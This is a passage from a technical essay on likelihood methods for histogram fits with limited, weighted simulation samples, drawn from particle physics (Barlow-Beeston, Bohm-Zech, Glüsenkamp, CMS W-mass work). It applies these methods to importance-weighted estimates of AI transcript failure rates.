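n_eff = N / (1 + c²)

In the uneven bin the mean weight is 2 and the standard deviation is 3, so c² is 2.25 and n_eff for the ten events is 10/(1 + 2.25), or about 3.1. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change n_eff. If the weights are positive, n_eff can't exceed N or fall below 1. Even moderate unevenness can halve n_eff, since by Bohm and Zech's figures 50 events with exponentially distributed weights are equivalent to 25 with equal weights.

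This also gives the missing error bar for the chat-and-coding example, where 4 chat failures of weight 0.625 and 6 coding failures of weight 2.5 gave a rate of 1.75%. The squared weights sum to 39, so the ten failures are equivalent to 7.8 equally weighted ones, and the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points.

### What the 1993 method does with unequal weights

Barlow and Beeston's likelihood can take weights without any new mathematics, as long as all the events from one source in one bin share the same weight. One of Barlow and Beeston's examples is a detector whose efficiency differs from bin to bin in a known way. Instead of discarding simulated events at random to imitate the losses, the physicist keeps them all and weights each bin by its efficiency. The prediction becomes

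fᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼᵢ Aⱼᵢ

and the solution for the expectations becomes Aⱼᵢ = aⱼᵢ/(1 + pⱼwⱼᵢtᵢ). The weight always appears multiplied by the strength, so it acts as a strength that varies between bins.

Events in the same bin can have different weights if the bin is wide or if the weight depends on a quantity the histogram leaves out. Barlow and Beeston then use the source's average weight in the bin. Both example bins have ten events with an average weight of 2, so the method gives both a relative error of 32%. For the uneven bin, that makes the variance too small by a factor of 3.25.

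Barlow and Beeston give the Σw² formula themselves and note that it implies a larger error than the unweighted formula, and that this error grows with the spread of the weights. They conclude that the method should be used only when the weights of a source differ little within any one bin. The average weight is itself an estimate, but under this condition its error is also small. If the weights are all too high by some factor, the fitted strength is too low by the same factor, so a small error in the average weight causes only a small error in the fitted strength.

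To see what the average weight does to a fit, take a single source with its strength fixed at 1 and suppose the bin has 30 real events against the predicted 20. With a simulated events of average weight w and d real events, the best-fitting prediction is

f = w(d + a) / (1 + w)

This is 2 × 40/3, or 26.7, for both bins. It should be higher for the uneven bin, because the fit should move a template with a 57% error toward the data more easily than one with a 32% error.

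### One unknown for each simulated event

Chirkin (2013), in *Likelihood description for comparing data with simulation of limited statistics*, avoids the average by giving every simulated event its own unknown expectation. Chirkin works on the IceCube neutrino detector and treats each simulated event as representing its own length of observing time. If the experiment ran for ten years and an event represents one year of simulated running, its weight is 10.

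For one bin with d real events, and with k labelling the simulated events in it, the log-likelihood is

ln L = d ln f − f + Σₖ (ln Aₖ − Aₖ), where f = Σₖ wₖAₖ

Glüsenkamp points out that this is the Barlow-Beeston likelihood with each event treated as a separate source that produced a count of 1. The 1993 solution therefore carries over, and there is still only one equation to solve per bin:

d / (1 − t) = Σₖ wₖ / (1 + wₖt), with Aₖ = 1 / (1 + wₖt)

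In the uneven bin with 30 real events, t is −0.040. The expectation of the heavy event rises from 1 to 1.77, while that of each light event rises only to 1.04. The heavy event's contribution to the prediction rises from 11 to 19.5 and the nine light events' combined contribution from 9 to 9.4, which brings the prediction to 28.9. The fit puts nearly all of the adjustment on the event that supplies nearly all of the noise, as it should. For the even bin, the prediction is still 26.7.

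The method is slower because each step of the solver has to run over all the events in the bin. It also fails in a bin that has real events but no simulated ones. Chirkin suggests either dropping such a bin or adding a small assumed rate of background noise.

Chirkin adds an optional term for the possibility that the simulation itself is somewhat wrong. It lets the true expectation for the data differ from the simulated one, with a penalty that grows as the squared logarithm of their ratio. For transcripts, a term like this could stand for inaccurate weights or an unrealistic test setting. But the simulated sample contains no information about how large a discrepancy to allow, so somebody has to decide. Glüsenkamp calls such additions "somewhat arbitrary".

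### Treating the total as a smaller count

Bohm and Zech's approach is cheaper. They replace the compound Poisson distribution by an ordinary Poisson distribution multiplied by a constant, chosen so that the mean and variance are right. In effect, the bin's real contents give way to n_eff imaginary events that all have the weight

s = Σw² / Σw

The uneven bin becomes 3.1 events of weight 6.5. If μ is the unknown true content of the bin, the effective count is a measurement of μ/s, and the log-likelihood is

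ln L = d ln μ − μ + n_eff ln(μ/s) − μ/s

Its maximum is at

μ = s(d + n_eff) / (1 + s)

With 30 real events, this gives 28.7 for the uneven bin.

| Treatment of the template | Even bin | Uneven bin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 20 | 20 |
| Average weight (1993) | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Effective count | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| One unknown per event | 26.7 | 28.9 |

It is no accident that the last two rows are so close. Chirkin solves the equation for t by Newton's method, starting from zero. If m is the sum of the weights, the first step gives

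t ≈ (1 − d/m) / (1 + d/n_eff)

Substituting this into d/(1 − t) gives exactly Bohm and Zech's formula for μ. So the effective count is a one-step approximation to the per-event answer, and in this bin the remaining steps change the prediction by less than 1%.

Bohm and Zech prove that, for positive weights, a compound Poisson distribution is always at least as skewed as the scaled Poisson distribution that replaces it, so the approximation can make the upper tail too light relative to the distribution's width. In the uneven bin, the compound Poisson has a skewness of 0.90 and the scaled Poisson has 0.57. A bell curve has zero skewness, so the scaled Poisson is still the better of the two simple choices. Bohm and Zech find the mismatch small in most practical cases, but warn that it can become large when there are many small weights and a few large ones. We should expect this pattern in transcripts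 when the source distribution rarely produces the conversations that matter most under the target.

Bohm and Zech tested the formula for μ in a million simulated experiments for each of several weight distributions. With exponential weights and an expected ten real and ten simulated events, the estimates were 2.7% too low on average, compared with 8.9% for a method based on bell curves. They suggest that physicists can usually generate enough events for the effective number to reach about 50, but an evaluator with only a few failing transcripts cannot reach that number.

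Glüsenkamp raises a more formal objection. An effective count of 3.1 is not a whole number, so a gamma function (which extends the factorial to fractions) has to replace the factorial in the Poisson formula, and the result is no longer a true probability. With fixed weights, the gamma-function term is constant and does not affect the fit. If the weights change with the theory under test, the term changes too and can distort the comparison. Bohm and Zech used the formula only to find the common expectation of data and simulation, as a step in a least-squares fit.

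### Effective counts with one factor per bin

The same substitution works in Conway's one-factor form with a Poisson constraint. With the effective number in place of the simulated count, the best factor for a bin with n real events and a prediction of ν is

β = (n + n_eff) / (ν + n_eff)

For the uneven bin this is 33.1/23.1, or 1.43, which again leads to a prediction of 28.7.

Dembinski and Abdelmotteleb (2022), in *A fast and stable approximate maximum-likelihood method for template fits*, derive the one-factor form from the full Barlow-Beeston likelihood and extend it to weighted events. When several processes contribute to a bin, they add up the variances first and compute a single effective number for the total prediction:

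n_eff = ν² / V, where V = Σⱼ pⱼ² Σw²

The inner sum runs over the simulated events of process j. The constraint in ROOT's example program uses a raw count of 400 for the peak bin, but this formula gives only about 110.

The real data can have weights as well, for instance to correct for events that the detector missed. Dembinski and Abdelmotteleb then replace the real count by its own effective number n′, and scale the prediction by r, the sum of the real events' weights divided by the sum of their squares:

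β = (n′ + n_eff) / (rν + n_eff)

When the real events are unweighted, r is 1 and the earlier formula returns.

They compared this likelihood with the 1993 Barlow-Beeston one and with a weighted version of Conway's Gaussian form. The artificial data had 250 signal and 750 background events on average, in 15 bins. For each of three simulation sizes, they generated and fitted 2,000 data sets, with and without random weights between 0 and 10. With unweighted templates, all three methods performed similarly apart from a few outliers. With weighted templates, the Barlow-Beeston fit underestimated the variance of the signal, while the other two estimated it about correctly.

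This test is harder on the 1993 method than one that followed Barlow and Beeston's instructions would be. Dembinski and Abdelmotteleb chose weights that give the weighted sum in a bin six to seven times the variance of a Poisson count of the same size. Most of that factor comes from the scale of the weights, which average 5. Dividing by the average weight first, as Barlow and Beeston prescribe, would leave only the effect of the spread. For weights spread evenly between 0 and 10, the spread multiplies the template's variance by 4/3. The direction of the result is surely right, but its size is a poor measure of how badly the average weight performs.

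### Averaging over the unknown expectation

All of these methods look for the single best value of each unknown expectation. The alternative is to average the probability of the real data over every plausible value. If λ is the true expected count in a bin, and the simulation implies a probability distribution P(λ) for it, then the probability of d real events is

P(d) = ∫ (e^(−λ) λᵈ / d!) P(λ) dλ

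Glüsenkamp (2017), in *Probabilistic treatment of the uncertainty from the finite size*, builds P(λ) out of one gamma distribution per simulated event. Gamma distributions are a flexible family for quantities that can't be negative. In the version that Glüsenkamp found to work best for a single sample, the contribution of an event of weight w follows an exponential distribution with mean w, and the integral has an exact solution:

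P(d) = D_d Πₖ 1/(1 + wₖ)

Here D₀ = 1, and each later D follows from the earlier ones:

D_d = (1/d) Σⱼ [Σₖ (wₖ/(1 + wₖ))ʲ] D_(d−j), with j running from 1 to d

This is the averaging counterpart of Chirkin's method, and for a single sample the two behave almost identically. The amount of computation grows with the number of simulated events times the square of the real count, so the method becomes slow in bins with many events.

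Argüelles, Schneider and Yuan (2019), in *A binned likelihood for stochastic models*, use a single gamma distribution for the whole bin, which makes theirs the counterpart of Bohm and Zech's method. They take the scaled Poisson formula as the likelihood of λ, give every λ the same prior probability, and apply Bayes' rule. The result is

P(λ) ∝ λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), with a = n_eff + 1 and b = Σw/Σw²

Averaging over it produces a *Poisson-gamma mixture*, also known as the negative binomial distribution:

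P(d) = [Γ(d + a) / (d! Γ(a))] × bᵃ / (1 + b)^(d+a)

where Γ is the gamma function. There is nothing to solve for, and the only inputs from the simulation are the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares.

If the expected count were exactly 20, the real count would have a standard deviation of 4.5. Under the mixture, the standard deviation is 8.1 for the even bin and 14.1 for the uneven one. A real count of 35 would be strong evidence against an exact prediction of 20, but unremarkable for a prediction based on 3.1 effective events.

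As a side effect, the flat prior raises the mean of λ by one effective weight, from 20 to 22 in the even bin and to 26.5 in the uneven one. Argüelles and colleagues also tried a prior that keeps the mean at 20. In simulated experiments with only 1,000 simulated events, the intervals from that version contained the true values less often than they should have, as did those from the Barlow-Beeston likelihood. The version with the flat prior did best. Its advantage over the other mixture therefore comes from the prior, which in effect adds one event to each bin. Adding one event is cautious when events are scarce, but one is not guaranteed to be the right number.

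### Glüsenkamp's comparison

Glüsenkamp (2019) writes these likelihoods in one notation and argues that they all approximate the compound Poisson distribution. Some use the best-fitting value of the unknown expectation, and the others average over it. The most successful of the new versions Glüsenkamp proposes gives each simulated process a gamma distribution based on that process's weights, then combines the distributions. It is the averaging counterpart of the Barlow-Beeston method, but it uses the full variance of the weights instead of their average.

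The tests used artificial data with a signal peak on a falling background, and varied the amount of simulation. In several settings the new version had less bias and better coverage than the older methods, but it needed a correction when simulated events were very scarce. A bin that contains one event may have a true average well below one, so the observed count is too high in the bins that the fit can use. Glüsenkamp corrects for this by averaging the count over the bins that the simulation eventually fills and, if that average is below one, subtracting the shortfall from the count in each bin.

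Empty bins mattered even more. When the background simulation was small, all the older methods gave badly biased signal estimates if they ignored bins with no simulated background events, however much signal was simulated. Barlow and Beeston's rule for empty bins, which lets only the strongest source have a non-zero expectation, makes the likelihood jump when a different source becomes the strongest. Glüsenkamp instead adds one artificial event for each process missing from a bin and gives it the largest weight found in the other bins.

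When all weights are equal, one can write down the exact compound Poisson distribution and average over it, using the true mean from a very large number of simulation runs. Glüsenkamp was surprised to find that this gave a large bias when there were few simulated events per bin, while approximating it with a smooth gamma distribution of the same mean and variance gave almost none.

Glüsenkamp suspects that the many separate peaks of the exact distribution are the cause. With events of weight 2, a simulated total can only be 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the exact distribution gives an expected count of 3 zero probability. The gaps come from how simulated totals vary, and the true expectation can lie within them. Glüsenkamp ran this test only with equal weights, but the uneven bin has the same kind of gaps, between totals near 9, 20 and 31.

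With the true mean and variance of the weights, the gamma version never produced intervals that were too narrow at any simulation size, but when these were estimated from the sample, no method removed the bias at every sample size. The choice of formula therefore matters less than how well the sample can be used to estimate the mean and variance. This is clearest in a bin with one event, because a single weight gives no information about how widely weights vary. Glüsenkamp warns against "blindly trusting a formula" and recommends checking significance with simulated experiments, though these also take a lot of computation.

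### Negative weights

Some event generators produce events with negative weights, which cancel contributions that other events have counted twice. The sum of squared weights still estimates the variance, since squaring removes the sign, but the negative weights reduce the sum of weights. If 20 of 100 events have weight −1 and the rest have weight +1, the total is 60 and the effective number is 3,600/100, or 36. In a sparse bin the total can be negative, and then the Poisson and gamma formulas have no meaning because an expected count can't be below zero. Bohm and Zech's proofs also assume positive weights. This problem doesn't arise for transcripts, because their importance weights are ratios of probabilities and so can't be negative.

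### Current use in particle physics

The CMS Collaboration's fitting tool uses one factor for a bin whose effective number is above a threshold, and one factor per process otherwise. With a threshold of 5, it would use a single factor for the bin with ten equal weights and a separate factor for each process in the bin with the heavy event, although both bins contain ten events and the weights in each sum to 20.

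Analyses at IceCube show why physicists want the weights to change during a fit. In *Searches for Non-Standard Neutrino Oscillations with the IceCube Neutrino Observatory*, Weigel (2026) used 10.67 years of data to look for a hypothetical fourth kind of neutrino that decays, and found no preference for the decay. The theory has several free parameters, including a mass difference, a mixing angle and the strength of the coupling that causes the decay. Each combination of values changes the share of neutrinos that survive passing through the Earth at every energy and angle, and so changes the expected histogram. Weigel also compared the likelihood of the real data with those of 999 simulated experiments, a kind of check that Glüsenkamp recommends. Such a check includes the noise in the templates only if the templates are redrawn along with the data.

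Work at Belle II, a detector at the SuperKEKB collider in Japan, takes the reuse of one fixed sample further. The experiment measured a rare decay of a B meson into a kaon and two neutrinos, and saw more of it than the standard theory predicts. Other theories would change both the rate of the decay and the distribution of the momentum that the neutrinos carry away. Gärtner (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, presents a way to test them without a new simulation. It stores the simulated events in a table, with a row for each bin x of the measured quantity and a column for each bin z of the true one. For a new theory, each column gets a weight w_z, the new theory's prediction for that bin divided by the old theory's. The new template is

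n′ₓ = Σ_z nₓ_z w_z

Anyone with the table and the old prediction can do this without the individual events. An evaluator could publish the same kind of table for graded transcripts, with failure categories as rows and strata as columns. Readers could then apply their own expected mix of uses.

Gärtner tried the method on artificial data with 8 measured bins and 24 true ones. The 24 bins were enough to reproduce the predictions of 100 randomly chosen theories to within about 1%. With a data set the size of Belle II's, the fit estimated a combination of the theory's parameters, whose true value was 14, at 13.9, with a 95% interval from 12.0 to 15.1.

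The test accounts for the simulation's limited size with one Gaussian factor per measured bin, whose relative width is 1/√N for a bin with a yield of N. This width is correct for events of equal weight. When a new theory gives the columns different weights, the effective number of events falls below N and the constraint is too tight. The table can be used to correct this if its entries are simulated counts. The variance of the new template is then Σ_z nₓ_z w_z², and the effective number follows as before.

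No such correction can supply events that the original simulation lacks, which Gärtner names as the method's main limitation. Where the new theory predicts far more events than the old one, a few simulated events get very large weights and the effective sample shrinks. Where the old theory predicts no events, the weight is infinite and there is nothing to reweight. Gärtner's only solution for those regions is to simulate and analyse new events under the new theory.

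## How often the physicists' intervals contain the true value

A likelihood can describe the noise in every bin correctly and still give intervals that contain the true value too rarely. Alexe, Bendavid and colleagues found this in *Under-coverage in high-statistics counting experiments with finite MC samples* (2024, published in a physics journal in 2026), even with thousands of real and simulated events in every bin, when the standard formulas should be most reliable.

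### Two templates that differ by 3%

The study uses an artificial measurement with 200 bins and 2 million expected data events, about half from a signal and half from a background. The signal puts about 5,000 events in every bin, and so does the background, except that it has 3% more in the first 100 bins. The simulation is as large as the data, so the template for each process also has about 5,000 events per bin. The fit estimates the strengths of the two processes, whose true values are both 1. The data determine the sum of the strengths very precisely but the individual strengths poorly, because a little more signal and a little less background give almost the same histogram.

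Alexe and colleagues generated and fitted 10,000 sets of data and simulation, and counted how often a nominal 68.3% interval contained the signal's true strength. They repeated this with the true strength 0.47 higher and 0.47 lower, a shift of five times the error that exact templates would give. An analyst doesn't know the true strength, so an interval is useful only if it has close to its nominal coverage at all three strengths.

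| Method | Equal strengths | Signal raised | Signal lowered | Average error at equal strengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templates treated as exact | 52% | 16% | 6% | 0.058 |
| One factor per bin | 68% | 26% | 10% | 0.080 |
| Full Barlow-Beeston likelihood | 44% | 45% | 45% | 0.137 |
| Full likelihood, calibrated on experiments simulated from the fit | 48% | 55% | 66% | 0.172 |
| Full likelihood, calibrated on experiments simulated from the truth | 66% | 67% | 68% | 0.229 |
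| Heuristic interval | 68% | 66% | 72% | 0.228 |

The 52% in the first row is the coverage expected when the fit ignores the simulation's noise. With as many simulated events as real ones, the variance of the mismatch between data and prediction is twice what the fit assumes, so the error bar is too short by a factor of √2 and contains the true value 52% of the time. Using one factor per bin corrects this at equal strengths, but coverage falls sharply when the signal's true strength changes, a failure that a test at equal strengths alone would miss.

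The full likelihood is the correct one for this problem, yet at equal strengths its intervals have worse coverage than intervals that ignore the noise. Their one advantage is coverage that is about the same for all three true strengths. Taking the error from the curvature of ln L at its maximum or from the points where ln L has dropped by 0.5 makes little difference.

### How noise makes similar templates look different

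Suppose the fit raises the signal's strength by δ and lowers the background's by δ. The prediction in each bin then changes by δ times the difference between the two templates. The true difference is 150 events in each of the first 100 bins and zero in the others. A slight change in the overall scale can absorb the average of this, which leaves a pattern of 75 events per bin, with opposite signs in the two halves. To find how precisely the data determine δ, square this pattern in each bin, divide by the variance of the real count, which is about 10,000, and add up the bins:

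200 × 75² / 10,000 ≈ 112

This is the *information* about δ. The error is one over its square root, or 0.094.

That calculation uses the true shapes, but the fit only has the simulated ones. A count of 5,000 typically fluctuates by about 71, so the difference between two such counts fluctuates by about 100, which is more than the 75 events that really distinguish the shapes. Upward and downward fluctuations both increase the sum, because it contains squares. On average they add

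200 × 100² / 10,000 = 200

The information calculated in the fit is therefore 312 units when the true amount is only 112, and the calculated error shrinks to 0.057. Almost two thirds of the apparent difference between the templates is noise, but the fit uses all of it to separate signal from background.

The noise also pulls the two strengths towards each other. The real data contain the true pattern but not the accidental one, so a fit to the sum of both recovers only 112/312, or 36%, of any real difference between the strengths. Barlow and Beeston's 1993 test showed the same effect when noisy templates pushed a true share of one third towards one half. When the true strengths are equal, the pull causes no bias, so one factor per bin reaches 68% coverage. When the signal's strength is 0.47 higher than the background's, the fit loses 64% of that difference. Since the sum of the strengths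 is nearly fixed, the signal comes out about 0.15 too low. The one-factor error bar in this case is 0.094, so the estimates centre 1.6 error bars from the truth. A bell curve with that offset would give 27% coverage, close to the 26% in the table.

Using one factor per bin can't remove the pull, because the factor scales both templates together and leaves their relative difference as noisy as before. In a second version of the test, Alexe and colleagues moved the two true strengths by 0.47 in opposite directions, which doubles the difference between them. The one-factor interval then contained the true value in 0.4% of trials.

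The full likelihood largely avoids the pull because it adjusts the two templates separately, but its error bars are still too short. Its median error is 0.132, almost exactly 0.094 × √2. That would be correct if noise affected only the total prediction and the difference between the shapes were known, but the fit has to estimate this difference from 400 noisy simulated counts, which makes the results vary more from trial to trial. Calibration on the true values gives an average correct error of 0.229. The full fit's error bars are about 60% of that length, and for a bell curve such bars would contain the true value about 45% of the time.

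### Why the error runs in one direction

The general version of the argument represents each parameter's effect on the histogram as an arrow with one component per bin. Part of the arrow for the parameter of interest can be imitated by combining the arrows of the nuisance parameters. The information is the squared length of the rest. If S is the true information, n the number of bins, p the number of nuisance parameters and v the noise variance of one component of the arrow, then the average information that the fit finds is roughly

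S + (n − p)v

With many more bins than parameters, nearly all of the noise points in directions that changes in the nuisance parameters can't reproduce, so it counts as information about the parameter of interest. In the artificial measurement, p is 1 and v is 1, which gives the 200 units above. Noise in the nuisance parameters' arrows usually has the same effect, because it makes changes in those parameters less able to reproduce the effect of the parameter of interest.

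Alexe and colleagues write in their abstract that the resulting error always makes intervals too short, but their algebra contains one exception. If the parameter of interest has an exact template and hardly resembles the nuisance parameters, noise in the nuisance parameters' templates makes the interval slightly too long. For templates with 5,000 events per bin, the information changes by about one part in 5,000, so the exception matters little in practice. A more serious limit is that the derivation treats the log-likelihood as a quadratic function of the parameters, which isn't true of the full Barlow-Beeston likelihood, so the main evidence that the full method also fails comes from the simulated trials.

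### How much simulation is enough

The rule that an interval ends where ln L has dropped by 0.5 rests on Wilks' theorem, which holds in the limit of large samples. Alexe and colleagues found no general principle for how large is large enough. For their artificial measurement, though, the ratio of spurious to genuine information puts the results in order. If ε is the difference between the templates, N the number of real events and k the ratio of simulated to real events, the ratio is

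16n / (kε²N)

The next table gives the coverage for several variations of the test's second version. The full method's figures are for equal strengths, and the one-factor figures are for unequal strengths.

| Change to the measurement | Spurious / genuine information | Full likelihood | One factor per bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8 | 44% | 0.4% |
| 100 bins instead of 200 | 0.9 | 55% | 11% |
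| Templates differ by 6% | 0.4 | 59% | 36% |
| 10 times the simulation | 0.18 | 65% | 55% |
| 20 bins | 0.18 | 64% | 60% |
| 10 times the data and simulation | 0.18 | 65% | 60% |
| Templates differ by 12% | 0.11 | 66% | 65% |
| 40 times the simulation | 0.04 | 67% | 68% |
| 100 times the data and simulation | 0.02 | 69% | 68% |

The number of events in a bin is a poor guide to whether the intervals are long enough. They are still too short with 100,000 real and 100,000 simulated events per bin. Larger samples eventually help because the genuine information grows with the data, while the spurious information depends only on the number of bins and the size of the simulation relative to the data.

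When the simulation is ten times the size of the data, as the old rule of thumb recommends, the full method's intervals fall slightly short of their nominal coverage and the one-factor method's fall far short. Croft calculated that such a simulation preserves 91% of the information, but assumed that the signal's shape was exact. Here both shapes are noisy and nearly the same.

Physicists can check for the problem without knowing the true templates by repeating the fit with a random half of the simulated events. Less simulation should mean a larger error, but in this measurement the error from the fit that treats the templates as exact fell from 0.0572 to 0.0447. The apparent information, which is one over the square of the error, therefore rose from 306 to 500. Halving the simulation doubles the spurious part of this information, so the increase of about 195 equals the spurious part in the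 original fit. Subtracting it from 306 leaves 111 of genuine information, which corresponds to an error of 0.095, the correct error for exact templates.

The heuristic interval builds on this corrected error. It takes its centre from the full Barlow-Beeston fit and sets the half-width to

σ = σ_exact × √(1 + 1/k) × (σ_full / σ_one-factor)

The square root adds the simulation's noise to the data's, and the last ratio accounts for templates that fluctuate separately. For the original measurement, this gives 0.094 × 1.41 × 0.137/0.080, or about 0.23. The interval had close to nominal coverage in every variation that Alexe and colleagues tried, including those with shifted strengths, but they do not prove that it works elsewhere. They also warn that it may be hard to compute for realistic fits with correlated templates.

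Simulated experiments, the check that Glüsenkamp recommends, are a weaker safeguard here than they seem. The usual procedure treats the fitted strengths and templates as the truth, generates new data from them, and uses the results to set the width of the interval. But the fitted templates keep much of the noise in the original ones, so the artificial data also contain the accidental differences, which make the two processes look easier to separate than they are. As a result, intervals calibrated on the fit contained the true value only 48% of the time at equal strengths. Varying the fitted values within their uncertainties as well makes the intervals contain it too often, up to 85% of the time when the signal's strength changes. Only calibration on the true templates, which are unknown in a real experiment, worked reliably.

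### The mass of the W boson

The artificial measurement imitates how physicists at the LHC can measure the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. They infer the mass from the momentum of the muons the W boson decays into. The distribution of muon momentum has a peak, and a slightly different mass shifts a few events from one side of the peak to the other, much as the extra 3% makes one half of the artificial histogram slightly higher.

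The CMS measurement used about 100 million events in roughly 3,000 bins. As Alexe and colleagues describe it, the fit determined the mass together with a few thousand nuisance parameters, and the simulation had about four times the statistical power of the data. The error bars were still moderately too short, so the collaboration had to inflate the statistical uncertainty of the templates to restore coverage. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) plots the uncertainty from simulation separately from that of the data, and repeats the measurement on five independent subsets of the data and simulation.

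Reweighting was part of the cause. For each nuisance parameter, the fit uses alternative templates, which are the histograms expected if the parameter moved by one standard deviation in either direction. CMS made these by reweighting the events of the original simulation. The fit works with the difference between each alternative template and the original, so the relevant noise is the noise in that difference.

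Suppose a bin has 10,000 simulated events of weight 1, and the alternative template should be 3% higher. Two independent simulations would give a difference of 300 ± 142. If reweighting gives every event a weight of 1.03, the difference is 300 ± 3, because both templates contain the same events and their fluctuations nearly cancel. But if half of the events get a weight of 0.53 and the other half 1.53, the average is still 1.03 and the difference is 300 ± 50. The fluctuations cancel less fully because the mix of light and heavy events varies from one simulation to the next. Reusing one sample therefore protects against spurious differences only to the extent that the weights within a bin are similar.

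Alexe and colleagues assume in their derivation that the templates fluctuate independently. They argue that this is approximately true of reweighted templates if most of the noise comes from the spread of the weights. Their trials use separate simulations for signal and background, so the trials don't test this argument directly.

### A finite library of templates

Noise in the templates also affects results obtained by interpolating between them. In *Statistical validation of template-based parameter extraction from toy thrust distributions*, Ilgin (2026) estimated the share of artificial collisions that produce three jets (narrow sprays of particles) rather than two. Nine templates cover shares from 0.10 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05, each with 5,000 simulated events in 20 bins. One method picks the template with the highest likelihood, and another interpolates between neighbouring templates.

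Ilgin ran 10,000 trials for each sample size with a true share of 0.30. With 200 real events, interpolation had a smaller typical error than the other method, at 0.036 against 0.040. With 2,000, its error was larger, at 0.016 against 0.013. As the data grew, the random spread of the interpolated estimates fell, but their bias rose from 0.003 to 0.006. Ilgin attributes the reversal to noise in the templates, which interpolation carries over to the values in between and more real data can't average out.

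The comparison favours the simpler method, because 0.30 is one of the nine values in the library. For true shares halfway between two templates, interpolation was better, and its largest bias was 0.003, against 0.007 for the simpler method. With 1,000 real events, picking from the library gave the right template in 92% of trials with 10 bins, 83% with 20 and 81% with 40. Increasing the size of the templates from 1,000 to 20,000 events raised the success rate from 68% to 90%. The results for bin number and template size both agree with the pattern in Alexe and colleagues' trials. However, Ilgin measured bias and typical error and did not calculate intervals, so the study provides no evidence about coverage.

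### Fitted strengths and known weights

The failure in Alexe and colleagues' study comes from estimating the strengths of similar templates. A reweighted failure rate with known weights doesn't require this. In the chat-and-coding example, the shares are given and the rate is a weighted sum. Its estimated variance is right on average, so noise doesn't systematically make the error bar shorter. (Very uneven weights can still make the interval too short, for a different reason.)

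The general argument supports this distinction. It implies that spurious information grows with the number of bins, and the coverage of the fits did fall as the bins became finer. A weighted sum does not depend on the bins. If an evaluator divides the ten failures in the example among a hundred categories, the weights still add up to 17.5 and their squares to 39.

Noise in a parameter's own arrow adds spurious information even when there are no nuisance parameters, so fitting the strength of a single template must have the same flaw. But the genuine information is then N, the number of real events, and the spurious information is n/k. The ratio of spurious to genuine information is one over the number of simulated events per bin, or 0.02% for 5,000 simulated events per bin. Fitting a strength is therefore harmless when the bins are well filled and the result depends on the size of a template,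 but dangerous when the result depends on a small difference between templates or the bins hold only a few events.

Evaluators would face the same danger if they inferred the shares of the strata from the data. Suppose they estimate the shares of coding and data analysis, which look much alike, by fitting templates to the lengths and topics of deployed conversations. The fit would determine the combined share well but the split badly, and the error bar on the split would be too short. If the failure rates are 2% for coding and 0.1% for data analysis, moving 10% of all conversations from one use to the other changes the estimated overall rate by 0.19 percentage points, and the sum of squared weights doesn't include that error.

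## Where the weights on transcripts come from

A transcript consists of a prompt c, which may be a whole conversation so far, and a response x. Its probability is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt, so its weight also has two factors:

w = [T(c) / S(c)] × [T(x given c) / S(x given c)]

If the same model writes the responses in the source and the target, the second factor is 1 and the weight is a ratio of the prompts' shares of use. If the prompts stay the same but the model changes, the first factor is 1 and the weight is a ratio of response probabilities. Evaluators can also create the difference between source and target themselves, by oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for it. These three kinds of weight differ in how widely they spread and how accurately anyone can know them.

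### Shares of use

If stratum k has a share sₖ of the source and tₖ of the target, every transcript in it has the weight

wₖ = tₖ / sₖ

A target share can't exceed 1, so the weight can't exceed 1/sₖ. Transcripts from a stratum that makes up 1% of the source can have a weight of at most 100. The shares also fix the effective number for the whole sample:

n_eff = N / Σₖ (tₖ² / sₖ)

In the chat-and-coding example, the source was 80% chat and the target is 50% chat, so the sum is 1.56 and the 1,000 transcripts are worth 640 equally weighted ones.

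Larger shifts reduce the effective number much more. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) reweighted a fixed set of labelled examples to predict a classifier's accuracy on new data. In one test on photographs of faces, the share of blurry photographs rose from 1% in the source to 30% in the target. The weights are 30 for a blurry photograph and 0.71 for a sharp one, so the formula puts the effective number at about a tenth of N. One type of classifier was right on 97.5% of the sharp photographs and 91% of the blurry ones, so its overall accuracy fell by almost two percentage points. The weighted estimate still missed the true accuracy by only 0.16 points on average, compared with 1.74 for the unweighted one.

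That test needed a single yes-or-no property. More often several properties shift at once, and nobody knows their target shares in advance. Chen and colleagues have users write *slicing functions*, short rules that mark whether an example has some property, such as containing the word "not". Ten rules allow 1,024 combinations, too many to count reliably, so the method fits a formula instead. In its simplest form this is

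w(x) = exp(Σᵢ δᵢ gᵢ(x)) / Z

where gᵢ is +1 if the example has property i and −1 if it doesn't, and Z makes the weights average 1 over the source. The method chooses the coefficients δᵢ by comparing the labelled source with an unlabelled sample from the target. At the best values, each property is exactly as common in the reweighted source as in the target sample. Further terms can handle correlated rules, and users can also enter how reliable they think each rule is.

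The weights can correct only for properties that the slices capture. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error that includes a term for how much the uncaptured properties differ between source and target within the slices. This term doesn't shrink as the sample grows. They show its effect on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With a single slice, the estimated accuracy was off by 16.9 points. More hand-written slices reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding a slice based on a classifier trained to tell source examples from target examples reduced it to 0.6 points.

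An evaluator shouldn't necessarily weight on every recorded property. Suppose the transcripts come from last month and the target is next month. If the month is one of the properties used for weighting, no transcript overlaps with the target and all the weights are zero, even though the month itself may have nothing to do with failures. Chen and colleagues use a similar example to argue for leaving out properties that shift but don't affect the outcome. Finer strata therefore reduce bias only if they separate uses with different failure rates, but they nearly always make the weights more uneven.

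Researchers have since applied the same ratio to language models. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses it to predict a model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an existing one. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a deployment-weighted score in which each benchmark question is weighted by its topic's share in deployment divided by the topic's share in the benchmark. They assume that trustworthy grades exist for only some questions, while auxiliary scores, such as another model's opinion of the answer, exist for all of them. If the graded questions happen to have higher auxiliary scores than the full set, the method adjusts the estimate by a fitted multiple of the difference. The adjustment reduces noise without requiring the auxiliary scores to be accurate. Their experiments test the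 accuracy estimates for individual topics and difficulty levels, but not the deployment-weighted score.

Zhang and colleagues also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of items:

R̂ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

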